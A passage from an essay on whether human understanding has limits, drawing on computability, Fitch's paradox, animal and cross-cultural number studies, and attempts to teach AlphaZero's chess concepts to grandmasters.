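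In one thought experiment, extraterrestrial anthropologists visited the earth about 40,000 years ago. Some reported that humans had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and so would never understand curved space-time or the behaviour of very small particles. Human biology has changed little since then, but physicists now have excellent theories of both. They developed these theories using instruments, mathematics and the work of earlier scientists.

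Tools can also help with intuition. Ernest Rutherford explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system, with electrons in place of planets. That picture would have meant little to people before Isaac Newton, who explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain. So an idea that once baffled people can become familiar enough to help explain a new one. Physics students begin by trusting the mathematics of quantum mechanics and carefully calculating even trivial results, while experts often sense that an answer is wrong before they can say why.

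For this reason, Boudry and colleagues think that if human understanding has a limit, it will be a gradual one. Each advance would take more effort than the last, but further advances would never become impossible. They accept that some future theory might be so difficult that only a few people, and eventually no one, could make intuitive sense of it.

The story of the anthropologists is good evidence against confident predictions of failure. It is weaker evidence that people will succeed everywhere, because it uses only problems people have already solved. If the anthropologists had also named something that really is beyond us, we could not tell the story about it.

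An endless supply of combinations can also leave things out, as it does for Hofweber's integer beings, who never reach one half. Boudry and colleagues could answer that scientists do more than recombine what they have, since new instruments bring in information from outside. Instruments did this for X-rays and radio waves, but it is less clear that they could bring in a new kind of concept, because someone still has to interpret the readings.

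The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert questions whether cognitive aids such as language give people new kinds of ability. In an essay on what people can know about things they cannot even conceive of, Wolpert (2022) describes language as perhaps the most important "cognitive prosthesis" humans have developed, but he thinks it is severely limited. Since mathematicians ultimately have to put their results into language, he asks whether mathematics is deeply limited too.

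Every theory or proof that people write down is a finite string of symbols. There are too few such strings to describe every real number separately. A more capable mind would have the same limit if it also used finite strings. Wolpert calls his answer to the larger question partial and "sideways". He raises a serious possibility but doesn't show that people are missing anything.

### Who has to prove what

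Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who says people will never solve a problem bears the burden of proof. That person should show that no possible combination of mind extensions, including ones nobody has invented yet, would bring people closer to solving it.

This is a fair demand on McGinn, who has declared that human intelligence will never solve the mind-body problem. To be sure of that, he would have to know what consciousness is, how the human mind works, and why the mind is unsuited to understanding consciousness, which is much of the understanding he says we can't have. Deutsch makes a point similar to Patel's. Anyone can call anything impossible, so a claim of impossibility needs an explanation of why the thing can't be done.

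Mistaken predictions about what science cannot do support the view that human understanding has no fixed ceiling. Raleigh's *What can we know about unanswerable questions?* recounts how Rutherford publicly dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms in September 1933. The physicist Leo Szilard read about it in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Raleigh also discusses the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's argument that nobody can identify a scientific question that will stay unanswered forever. On this argument, we cannot predict what future scientists will be able to answer because they will use concepts that nobody has today, just as Aristotle could not have considered questions about quantum physics.

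Rescher's argument also counts against optimists, because if nobody can foresee the concepts of future science, nobody can know in advance that they will be enough. The demand made by Boudry and colleagues applies only to people who name a particular mystery. Hofweber's argument from analogy was meant to show that some facts are probably beyond us, so people who accept it can't be expected to say which. The burden of proof should fall on whoever makes the more definite claim, and Deutsch's claim that people can understand everything that any mind can is at least as definite as McGinn's. Boudry and colleagues' position is easier to defend, because they say only that a hard limit is implausible and that nobody can rule one out.

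Their demand covers tools that do not exist, but Turing met a comparable one when he proved that no program could ever perform a certain task, including programs that nobody had written. He could do this because he had defined exactly what a program is, and nobody has defined a mind extension as exactly.

### Problems that no program can solve

Some programs eventually stop, and others run forever. It would be useful to know which a given program will do. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it found one that was not the sum of two prime numbers. Anyone who knew whether it stops would know whether every such number is a sum of two primes. Turing's "halting problem" is to find one method that correctly determines, for every program, whether it stops. His proof that no program can do this runs roughly as follows.

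1. Suppose that there is such a program, called Halt. Given the text of any program and an input for it, Halt correctly reports whether that program would eventually stop.
2. Use Halt to build another program, called Contrary. Given the text of a program, Contrary asks Halt whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If the answer is "it stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "it runs forever", Contrary stops.
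4. Now give Contrary its own text. If Halt reports that Contrary stops, Contrary runs forever. If Halt reports that Contrary runs forever, Contrary stops.
5. Halt is wrong either way, so there cannot be a program that is always right.

If Deutsch is right that all thinking is computation, every possible mind has this limit. An artificial intelligence could settle many cases that people cannot, but it could have no method for settling them all. Mathematicians have considered machines with an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers the halting problem for ordinary programs. Such a machine could solve a problem that no computer can, but by the same argument, it could not solve the halting problem for machines with the same oracle.

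Kurt Gödel had proved a closely related limit in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, stated exactly enough that a machine can check any proof. According to Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, Gödel showed that no useful system of this kind can prove every true statement it contains. He constructed a statement of arithmetic that amounts to "this statement has no proof in this system". If the system proved this statement, it would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, it cannot prove the statement, which is therefore true.

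The halting problem leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a formal system proved every truth about which programs stop, and no falsehoods. Someone could then write a program that went through all possible proofs in order of length until it found one showing whether a given program stops. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So if a formal system proves no falsehoods, there must be programs that run forever although the system cannot prove it.

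Gödel's theorem identifies a statement that a particular system of axioms cannot prove, not a truth that nobody could ever prove. Mathematicians can add the statement to the axioms, but the new system will then have an unprovable statement of its own. A mind that knew of better axioms than ours could therefore prove more than we can, but it could never prove every mathematical truth. People know that Gödel's statement is true only if they know that the system contains no contradiction, and for complicated systems they may not. This is an objection to the argument, made by some philosophers and physicists, that human minds must be more than machines because people can see that the statement is true.

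Deutsch accepts these results but doubts that they limit understanding. If the laws of physics contained a function whose values nobody could calculate, he argues, physicists could still write it as f(x) and study its properties, although they could not predict everything that depended on it. He also accepts that no computer could simulate the whole universe, since it would have to simulate itself. Wolpert has proposed a more general limit on what anything inside the universe can know about the past, present or future. Limits like these would leave every mind ignorant of something without giving one mind an advantage over another.

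### Truths that only somebody else can know

In 1963, the logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that if there is a truth nobody ever knows, there is also a truth nobody could know. He had received the argument in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom scholars identified sixty years later as the logician Alonzo Church. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) gives the proof in symbols. Here it is in words, with p standing for any statement.

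1. Suppose that p is true but nobody ever knows it.
2. Then the longer statement "p, and nobody ever knows p" is true.
3. Suppose that somebody knew the longer statement. They would know both halves of it.
4. Since they knew the first half, somebody would know p.
5. Since people can only know what is true, the second half would be true, and nobody would ever know p.
6. This is a contradiction, so nobody could know the longer statement, even though it is true.

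Suppose the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* that ever lived was even, and nobody ever finds out. Then the statement "the number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was" is true. Somebody could have found out that the number was even, but then the statement would have been false.

The proof is a problem for philosophers who think that every truth can be known, because it implies that every truth is known if they are right. Some have responded by changing the rules of logic. Dorothy Edgington suggested that someone in a different possible situation might know that p is true and unknown in ours. Neil Tennant proposed limiting "all truths are knowable" to statements that can be known without contradiction. *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (2026) notes that many proposed solutions face the charge of being ad hoc. Someone who thinks that truth does not depend on what anyone can know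 can accept the proof's conclusion without these solutions.

The argument also works with "no human" in place of "nobody". Suppose p is true and no human ever knows it. No human could know the statement "p, and no human ever knows p", because a human who knew it would know p, which would make its second half false. An extraterrestrial could know the statement, because its knowing p doesn't mean that any human does. So if there is such a p, and a nonhuman mind knows both p and that no human ever knows it, that mind knows a truth that no human can know.

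We nevertheless understand every word of this truth, so it is not ineffable and nobody is cognitively closed to it. The extraterrestrial could say the sentence to us but could not make us know it, because if it convinced us, with good evidence, that the number of dinosaurs was even, the claim that no human ever knows this would be false.

The result also does not show that the other mind is superior. People could know that p is true and that no extraterrestrial will ever know p, but no extraterrestrial could know both. Routley, in *Necessary limits to knowledge*, uses Fitch's proof to argue that any knower, human or not, has such limits. He has to argue separately that some ignorance is unavoidable, because the proof does not apply to a community that already knows everything. The human version of the result also depends on who counts as human, which may have no clear answer if people add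 hardware to their brains as Deutsch suggests. Humphreys (2011), in *Unknowable Truths*, raises a related question about which abilities to grant "enhanced agents", who might go beyond the concepts they started with.

Fitch's result refutes the simple claim that people could know every truth. But it depends on a statement that refers to our own ignorance, so it doesn't show that any truth about dinosaurs or consciousness is beyond us. Deutsch could accept the result and still say that people can understand every explanation.

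### Whether advanced AI must be incomprehensible

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks results like these do separate people from advanced machines. His *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of some decisions a "superintelligent" system would make.

One of Yampolskiy's arguments comes from the theory of automata, which are simple mathematical models of computers. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It cannot check whether an arbitrarily long row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets, because it eventually runs out of states to count with. A machine that also has a stack of symbols can do this by adding a symbol for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. More powerful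 automata can recognise patterns that this machine cannot. He thinks people will similarly fail to understand some of a superintelligence's explanations.

The theorems about automata are correct but do not apply here, because a person with enough paper can do anything a Turing machine can, and so belongs to the same class as any computer. Yampolskiy concedes that people and machines are in the same class "theoretically, given infinite time". He argues that in practice, a machine that can hold a trillion items in working memory would seem to have infinite memory to people, who can hold about seven. This is a limit of speed and memory, which Deutsch already allows for. Every real computer also has fixed memory and is, strictly speaking, a very large finite automaton.

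Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind could not fully understand some possible minds, because it has a finite number of possible states and they have far more. This would follow if understanding something required a separate mental state for each of its states. But an engineer can understand a counter that runs up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ without having a thought for each number, because the same short rule governs every step. The argument is stronger for a system that no short rule describes. Yampolskiy gives the example of a neural network that weighs a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is inaccurate, and one that lists all hundred with their weights is of little use.

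He is right that there is a trade-off, but it comes partly from requiring complete accuracy. As he points out, people cannot fully explain how they recognise a face. For many purposes, an applicant only needs to know which changes would have led to a different decision.

In another argument, Yampolskiy matches an AI system's decisions with mathematical statements, and explanations of those decisions with proofs. Gödel showed that some truths have no proof in a given formal system, so Yampolskiy infers that some decisions have no explanation. But a program reaches a decision in a finite number of steps, and a record of those steps proves that it had to produce that output. Gödel's theorem could at most prevent someone from proving that the decision was a good one. Yampolskiy admits that his matching may not preserve what the decisions mean.

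His arguments do not show that a machine could have thoughts of a kind that people cannot have. He has a stronger case that some correct explanations would be too long for anyone to take in. In his example, a chess program justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. The opponent replies 11 times before the final move. With ten possible replies each time, a complete explanation could cover 100 billion lines of play. A good player could understand any one of them but would never have time to read them all.

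## What animals, children and people without number words show

The argument from analogy assumes that other animals have conceptual limits that no training or tool could remove, and that humans have limits of the same kind. Researchers can test parts of both claims, and both are less certain than the squirrel example makes them seem.

Many of the experiments are about number, because it is easy to check whether someone can tell seven things from eight. Pepperberg and Carey (2012), in *Grey Parrot Number Acquisition*, describe two abilities that people share with many animals, neither of which is enough to give someone the idea of exactly 19. The first is keeping track of up to about four objects individually. The second is estimating larger quantities. The errors in these estimates grow with the quantity, so it is easy to tell 10 from 20 at a glance but not 19 from 20.

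### Chimpanzees and a parrot learn numerals

English-speaking two-year-olds can often recite "one, two, three, four, five", but they know the exact meaning of only "one". About nine months later they learn "two", then within months "three" and "four". They then work out that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before it, so they can use any number they can count to without learning each one separately.

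*Use of numbers by a chimpanzee* (1985) describes how the primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa taught a five-year-old chimpanzee called Ai to choose the numeral for the number of items in a display, from one to six. Shown five red pencils, she could press the keys for "red", "pencil" and "5". She later learned the numerals up to 9, and another chimpanzee, Sheba, learned them up to 8. The training took years. Pepperberg and Carey report that neither chimpanzee learned the later numerals in fewer trials than the earlier ones, so they apparently never made the child's discovery.

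The chimpanzees Ai and Sheba were taught numbers differently from children, so their apparent limit may not be fixed. Children learn the list of number words before they know what most of them mean, whereas Ai and Sheba learned each numeral together with its quantity and had no list to generalise from. Children also come to understand counting more gradually than it seems. Davidson, Eng and Barner found in 2012 that many children who could count out a requested number of objects still did not know that adding one object always leads to the next number in the list.

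Irene Pepperberg taught a grey parrot called Alex in a way closer to how children are taught. He could already say how many objects he saw, up to six. He spent more than a year learning to name the numerals 7 and 8, mainly because the words were hard for him to pronounce, and then learned that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8. Nobody had used the new words for groups of seven or eight objects. But when Pepperberg showed him such groups and asked how many objects there were, he answered correctly on 22 of 30 trials. Guessing among the three words he used would have produced about 10 correct answers.

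In another test, Alex saw three groups of objects in different colours and heard a question such as "What color seven?" He answered all 12 questions about seven and eight correctly. Half of the trays included a group of nine or ten, but he never chose it. His training was consistent with "seven" meaning 10 and "eight" meaning 20, so he must have assumed that each numeral stood for one more than the last. Pepperberg and Carey suggest that his earlier lessons, which always paired numbers that differed by one, may have helped.

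Alex was only one bird, and he extended the list by only two numbers. Nobody knows whether he could have continued, and he showed no sign of understanding that numbers never end. But he did something no animal had done before, and Pepperberg and Carey believe no earlier study had given an animal the chance. Failures by animals with other kinds of training are therefore weak evidence of what their species cannot do in principle.

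Pepperberg and Carey proposed a similar test for chimpanzees that knew the order of the numerals but not their quantities. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa taught five such chimpanzees, and a sixth named Ai, to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order in *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (2023). One of the six, Pal, ordered two-digit numerals without a mistake. But these experiments tested only order, so they do not show whether a chimpanzee could make Alex's inference.

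### Matching relations instead of objects

Some psychologists think the important difference between people and animals is the ability to reason about relations. In a standard test, the animal sees a pair of identical objects, such as two cups. It must then choose which of two other pairs matches, such as two identical shoes or a key and a ball. Neither pair contains a cup, so the animal can match only the relation of being the same.

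For years, only chimpanzees with language training passed. In 1997, Thompson, Oden and Boysen reported that three chimpanzees without such training did as well as Sarah, who was famous for her work with symbols. The three had learned to use plastic tokens or numerals, and the researchers concluded that experience with symbols made the difference. Monkeys find the task much harder. Fagot and Thompson reported in 2011 that six of 29 baboons learned it after many thousands of trials.

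Darwin held that human and animal minds differ only in degree. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli called this "Darwin's mistake" in 2008. They argued that an animal could pass the matching test by noticing how varied each pair looks, without any idea of sameness. They also argued that only people understand relations based on the roles things play. For example, a child can see that a nest is to a bird as a house is to a person, although a nest looks nothing like a house.

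If they are right, animals lack a whole way of thinking, as the argument from analogy requires. But the chimpanzees' results also support optimists such as Boudry and colleagues, because a few tokens seem to have improved what these animals could do. Some of their apparent limit came from lacking symbols, just as many human limits come from lacking mind extensions.

### People without words for exact numbers

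The Pirahã are a few hundred people who live along the Maici River in the Brazilian Amazon. Their language has three words for quantity, which researchers once translated as "one", "two" and "many". In *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, Gordon (2004) studied the Pirahã to ask whether a language can prevent its speakers from having a concept.

He gave seven adults tasks that didn't require number words. In the simplest, he laid out a row of batteries and asked the participant to lay out a matching row. People were accurate with up to two or three batteries and right about three-quarters of the time with more. They did much worse if they saw the objects for only a second. In another task, they watched him put nuts in a can and take them out one by one, and had to say whether any were left.

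The Pirahã's average answer was close to the correct number, and the spread of their answers was about 15 percent of that number, much as it is for American college students who have to estimate. Gordon concluded that the Pirahã understood the tasks but could not represent exact quantities above three, and called this a rare case of language determining thought.

Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, came to a different conclusion. They first showed that the Pirahã have no word even for "one". When the researchers started with one spool of thread and added more, people used the supposed word for "one" only for a single spool. But when they started with ten and took spools away, people used it for as many as six, so it seems to mean something like "few".

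The team then repeated Gordon's tasks with 14 adults, using spools and rubber balloons. The participants matched a visible row of spools correctly on 54 of 56 trials. They were right on only 24 of 56 when the researchers hid the spools, and on 24 of 56 when the row pointed away from them. Frank and colleagues concluded that the Pirahã understand, without number words, that two groups can match exactly, but have no way to keep track of an exact number across space or time. On this view, number words are a tool for remembering and communicating exact numbers.

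As Frank and colleagues acknowledge, a person can match a row by putting one balloon next to each spool, without thinking about the total. Their results therefore don't show that the Pirahã can think about exactly seven spools.

Frank's team suspected that Gordon's participants made mistakes because his batteries rolled about on an uneven surface. This explanation became less likely when the anthropologist Caleb Everett and the linguist Keren Madora repeated the test with spools and balloons. Everett (2013) reports in *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* that 14 other Pirahã adults matched the visible row on only 32 of 56 trials. On the two harder tasks, they scored exactly the same as Frank's participants. Everett also learned that Madora had tried to teach counting, with invented number words, in the village that Frank's team later visited. He thinks this is the most plausible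 reason for the difference, but he cannot be certain.

The Pirahã differ from Americans in many ways besides number words, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) avoided this problem in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* by studying 30 adults from one people, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, who vary in how high they can count. In a matching task, individuals switched from exact matching to estimating at or before the highest number they could count to. This result is stronger evidence than a comparison between distant cultures, although people who count higher may also have had more practice with numbers of every kind.

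By contrast, *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, April 2026) tested people who do have number words. An earlier description credited their language, Awetý, with only five to ten number terms, but the researchers found twenty. On exact matching and subtraction tasks with numbers up to 20, 12 Awetý speakers did about as well as 12 speakers of Brazilian Portuguese.

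Words may not be the only tool for handling exact numbers. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes research on Australian children whose languages lack words for high exact numbers. They did as well as English-speaking children from Melbourne on several tasks involving exact numbers by relying on spatial patterns, which the Melbourne children rarely used. Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, notes that an abacus can represent very large numbers without words.

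None of these people are cognitively closed to exact numbers. McGinn's definition concerns types of mind, and a Pirahã adult has the same type of mind as a mathematician. Everett expects that Pirahã people would do very well on the tasks if they learned number words as children. The Pano languages, another Amazonian family, have few traditional numerals. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* reports that their speakers have recently been inventing number expressions and borrowing Spanish ones as trade with outsiders grows.

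The Pirahã studies nevertheless show that a whole community can live well without a basic concept, or at least without the means to use it, and feel no need for it. This makes it easier to believe that everyone might be missing something. The studies also support the optimists, because people somewhere invented the missing tool with no one to teach them how to count past four.

### What people blind from birth know about colour

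Experiments suggest that blind people understand far more about colour than a story told by Locke implies. In the story, a studious blind man says he finally understands what scarlet is, and that it is like the sound of a trumpet. Locke took this to show that nobody can get the idea of a colour from words.

In 1978, the psychologist Gloria Marmor asked people to judge how similar pairs of named colours were. The judgements of people blind from an early age produced roughly the same colour circle as those of sighted people, with orange between red and yellow. The blind participants had presumably learned this from how other people talk.

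Kim, Bedny and colleagues asked in 2021 whether blind people only memorise facts about colour or also understand them. Adults blind from birth were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but the two groups reasoned about colour in the same way. Both expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be more alike in colour than two cars. They gave similar explanations, saying that a fruit's colour comes from the kind of thing it is and a stop sign's colour helps it do its job, while people can paint a car any colour. Both groups also applied this reasoning to invented objects.

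The blind participants had learned the explanations better than the facts, the opposite of what Locke would have predicted. They still lack the experience of seeing red, but the results weaken the inference that people who lack a sense cannot understand what others perceive with it. They also support the objection that people might be able to state a theory of a bat's experience without having that experience.

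However, blind people learn about colour from a community of people who can see. The results suggest that we could learn a great deal about a sense we lack from creatures that had it and could talk to us, but they don't show that we could work it out alone.

### Whether anyone can learn a completely new concept

The experiments on number raise the question of whether children acquire a new concept when they learn to count or only learn a word for one they already had. Fodor, who thought every mind is bounded, argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody can learn a completely new concept. Suppose a psychologist teaches someone the made-up word "dax", which applies to anything red and square.

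1. The learner has to guess what "dax" means and test the guess against examples.
2. To guess that it means "red and square", she must already be able to think about redness, squareness and the combination of the two.
3. Learning the word therefore gives her a new label or a new combination, but nothing she could not have thought before.
4. The same is true of every concept that people learn in this way.
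5. Concepts that are not combinations of others must therefore be innate.

Fodor also thought that very few words have definitions like that of "dax". He concluded that most of the concepts people express in single words are innate, and accepted that this included the concept of a carburettor. In his view, experience can trigger such a concept but does not build it. If he is right, everyone is born with all the basic concepts they will ever have, and a thought that needs any other basic concept is permanently out of reach.

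Susan Carey, a psychologist at Harvard and Pepperberg's co-author, rejects this conclusion. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), she argues that children build the idea of a whole number from abilities none of which can represent it alone, a process she calls "bootstrapping". They first learn "one, two, three, four, five" as a list of sounds in a fixed order. They then connect the first few words with small groups of objects they can keep track of. They notice that the next word in the list means one more object, and conclude that this holds for the rest of the list. "Seven", which began as an almost meaningless sound, now means exactly seven, which neither of the abilities that children share with animals can represent.

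Fodor's supporters reply that the last step is just a guess of the kind he described. A child who guesses that the next word always means one more must already be able to think "one more" and "always". Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield add that the child's experience with small numbers fits this rule and a system in which the words run up to some number and then start again at one, like the hours on a clock, equally well. So the child must bring something to the task that leads her to the right rule.

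The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. A programming language with a handful of basic commands can express every possible computation. A programmer who writes a chess program in it creates something the language did not come with, but does not make the language more powerful. In 2012, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman used this idea in a computer model of a child learning to count. They gave the model a few basic operations and examples of number words. It learned the first few words one at a time and then switched to a general rule for counting, much as children do.

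Fodor can therefore be right that learning never adds to what a mind could in principle express, and Carey can also be right that a two-year-old has no concept of seven. The closure view also requires that the concepts a mind starts with leave something out, which Fodor does not show. They might, since even a language that can express every computation could lack a concept of some particular thing in the world, such as the property McGinn calls P.

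### A difference of degree or an open-ended ability

Pitt, Leib and colleagues (2026), in *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data*, tested 141 children from the United States and the Tsimane' villages for a general ability to discover rules. In one experiment, 97 children watched an adult sort coloured balls into containers without explanation, then continued the sequence. In the other, Tsimane' children aged 7 to 12 saw a short row of coloured shapes and had to make its "sibling" out of different shapes. They could not solve this by copying, because some of the new rows had to be longer than the original or include an extra kind of shape.

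In 45 percent of these attempts, the children made a row that exactly matched one of the researchers' target patterns, and their other attempts were usually close. To explain the children's choices, the researchers compared computer models. A model that looked for a rule predicted the choices better than models that tracked only which items tended to follow each other. In the first experiment, this was true for 95 of the 97 children, including those who had never been to school.

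The researchers describe the children as composing small mental programs, and note that a very small set of basic operations can express every computation. This is the kind of open-ended ability that Deutsch attributes to people. But discovering rules for rows of shapes does not show that the children could discover every possible rule. Pitt and colleagues also say the ability may not be unique to humans. Rhesus macaques have learned nested patterns and applied them to new items, though more slowly than people. The difference could be one of kind, or it could come from how much information each species can hold in mind.

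Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, argues that humans differ in kind from other species because only humans can get beyond the picture of the world they were born with. Babies a few months old expect solid objects not to pass through each other and to move other objects only by touching them, yet physicists have theories that violate such expectations. Vlerick accepts that human biology might rule out some ways of representing the world, so that alien scientists could have theories we would find unintelligible, but he denies that this would put any part of the world beyond our own theories.

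The argument from analogy works only if animals have strict limits and people have limits of the same kind, and the experiments do not establish either. If people have an open-ended ability that other animals lack, a squirrel's limits are poor evidence of ours. The argument is also weak if the difference is one of degree. A parrot that fails to understand arithmetic because it has too little memory or the wrong training is not cognitively closed to arithmetic, just as we are not cognitively closed to the exact distances between all the grains of sand on earth.

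These studies do not refute the argument either. A new ability may have appeared after our lineage split from that of chimpanzees, but nothing in the studies shows that it was the last one possible. An open-ended ability can also be incomplete, like that of Hofweber's integer beings. To defeat the analogy, an optimist would have to show that the human ability is complete as well as open-ended, which no comparison with simpler animals could do.

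A difference of degree could also matter a great deal in practice. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that human thinking works as it does because people have short lives, one brain each and no way to copy what they know directly into someone else. All animals have these limits, and people partly get around them through teaching, writing and the division of labour. Machines need not have them, since engineers can add processors and copy what one system has learned into another. If memory and training account for most of the difference between a physicist and a parrot, a machine with far more of both might be as hard for the physicist to follow as the physicist is for the parrot, even if people could in principle form every concept it had.

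## Whether machines form concepts that people lack

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. If training can lead a machine to concepts that people lack, AlphaZero is a good place to look for them.

People could lack a concept because nobody has come across it yet, even though anyone would understand it once they saw it. Other missing concepts might take effort to learn. Only a concept that people could never learn would show that they are cognitively closed to something.

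### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the program AlphaZero for ideas that do not appear in human chess, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. They published the study as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* in 2025, after releasing a first version in 2023.

AlphaZero has a neural network that rates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure that uses the network to explore possible continuations. When the network processes a position, each of its units takes on a numerical value. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each unit in a layer. Multiplying each unit's value by its weight and adding the results gives a measure of how strongly the concept is present.

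1. They picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. These were likely to involve something the program had learned late in its training.
2. In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with weaker lines that its search had considered. They looked for a list of weights, mostly zeros, that gave a higher total at every step of the chosen line than at the same step of the weaker ones.
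3. They searched for other positions in which the same weights separated the chosen line from a weaker one. These became the examples of the concept.
4. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in these examples, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. They wanted concepts that this "student" could learn.
5. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than games between human grandmasters did.

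The fourth step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Students trained on examples of one concept improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After a short course of examples, the first group reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of training.

In the last step, the researchers ran both sets of games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the values of its units. In one late layer, the values from human games varied in 7,857 independent ways and those from AlphaZero's games in 8,269, about 5 percent more. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept from the main patterns in each set. They rejected 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts because the patterns from AlphaZero's games did not consistently match them more closely than the patterns from human games did.

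This tests what people play, which is not quite the same as what they know. A grandmaster could know an idea that almost never comes up in games between people.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

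| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's moves | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because results this uneven imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The improvement is still unlikely to be pure chance, but it is less certain than the published figure suggests.

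It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may have picked up the particular concepts, or they may only have realised that the answers would be strange and started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility, but think it less likely for players who always look for unusual ideas. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random moves by AlphaZero would have helped to settle the question, but the study only made a comparison of this kind for the student networks. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept, which seems right given that only four grandmasters took part.

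In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, where Black can attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The detour seems to waste a move, but it draws the pawn forward, which leaves a weakness near Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which are normally worth much less. White is better after this trade only because Black's pawn has moved, and would otherwise be lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two of four afterwards.

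Chess players already know that provoking a weakness can be useful and that a queen is sometimes worth sacrificing, but the way AlphaZero combined such ideas surprised the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues suggest that people habitually associate certain ideas with certain positions, while AlphaZero puts less emphasis on the value of the pieces. In Fodor's terms, the program may have found new combinations of old concepts, which would be new to people but not beyond their understanding.

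The researchers struggled to describe the concept. In another of its examples, White sacrifices a pawn that shelters its own king, and they admit that it isn't obvious what this has in common with the bishop move. The concept is close to the nameless distinctions that Pierucci and colleagues had in mind, except that a person seems to have partly learned it from examples.

### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

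Professional Go players have been learning from machines for years. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo went on to win that game.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a Go program to assess more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Scientific American reports that the quality of the players' decisions stayed roughly level for 66 years, then began to improve after AlphaGo's matches in 2016 and 2017. Players also started leaving familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average contributed less to good decisions than familiar ones, but Shin and colleagues found that the later improvement was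 associated with more novelty.

A Go player can memorise a program's answer to a common opening without knowing why it works, so playing better moves does not require new concepts. A way of playing the whole game is harder to memorise. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another, which they call "strategic tension". When it is high, one move can affect the safety of several groups of stones.

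In professional games, tension was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007. It rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed above its old level. Professional games now have almost as much tension as those of a strong program. AlphaGo cannot be the only cause, because the rise began eight years before its match with Lee, when earlier programs were improving. Cerioli and colleagues also found that people make more mistakes as unresolved fights accumulate, while the error rate of a mixed group of programs seemed to stay low. So people may have learned from machines to enter these positions without learning to handle them as well as machines do.

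People also can't necessarily explain what the machines are doing. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, write that people have yet to understand the general idea behind AlphaGo's 37th move. Language models might help, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) expresses hope because they can now give reasons for their actions in English. But Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, found that leading language models explain the moves of chess programs poorly. They judged an explanation by whether its idea applied to new positions, and the models often just described what was on the board. A method that looks for properties present in one continuation but not in another nearly tripled the average score, and it also found useful concepts in Go. Some of the difficulty therefore came from poor explanations rather than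 the ideas themselves.

### Whether capable learners end up with the same concepts

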